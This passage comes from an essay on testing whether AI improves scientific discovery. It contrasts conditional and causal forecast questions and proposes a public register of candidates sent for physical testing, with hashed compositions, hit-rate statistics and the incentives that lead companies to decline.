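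A simpler question, whether projects that use AI will succeed more often than projects that do not, would not show whether AI caused the success. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that such a conditional forecast differs from a causal one. Richer companies may be more likely both to use AI and to succeed, so AI projects could do better even if AI added nothing. The chip question avoids this problem by drawing lots, and the drone question avoids it by switching the AI on and off at random. The sealed list in the materials question is weaker, because chemists who did not list the ceramic might still have found it a year later.

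Astral Codex Ten also reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so regular AI forecasts for all three drafts would cost little. These forecasts may be less reliable here. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* finds that skill in scientific reasoning is a poor predictor of skill in forecasting scientific results.

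### A public register of physical tests

Three questions cover only three kinds of product. A public register of candidates sent for physical testing would cover a whole field and supply the missing totals needed to calculate success rates. Registers of clinical trials similarly help to reveal unpublished results in medicine.

Before testing a candidate, a laboratory would record in a register who or what proposed it, its predicted performance, the pass mark, the number of samples and the reporting deadline. It would add the result after the test. The register would list overdue results as unreported, and readers could count them as failures when calculating a hit rate. Candidates chosen by people should go into the same register for comparison.

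A laboratory could hide the composition at first by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that describes the composition. Nobody can calculate the composition from the code, but anyone can later check that the revealed composition produces it. Rivals might still discover the composition by trying every plausible one until the code matched, so the laboratory should add a long random string to the text before calculating the code.

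If 50 laboratories each registered 200 candidates a year, the register would gain 10,000 results annually. That would be enough to detect a rise in the hit rate from 5% to 6% between one year and the next, if the pass marks stayed equally hard. Comparing predictions with measurements would also show how much the winner's curse inflates those for the models' best candidates. The failed attempts would help other researchers train better models.

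Companies would have good reasons to refuse. Even without compositions, the entries could reveal which property a company was working on and how fast it was working. Publishing too much before filing a patent can forfeit protection in many countries. A start-up that had told investors about thousands of discoveries might not want those investors to see that 3% had worked. Delaying publication by two years would ease the first two concerns but not the third.

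Refusing to register would therefore be only weak evidence of a poor record. If 80% of companies with low hit rates and 60% of those with high hit rates refused, a refusal would lower a company's odds of having a high hit rate by a quarter. Public funders could avoid the problem by making registration a condition of their grants. For weapons, an auditor with access to classified programmes, such as GAO, could keep the entries secret and publish only the yearly number of tests and successes.
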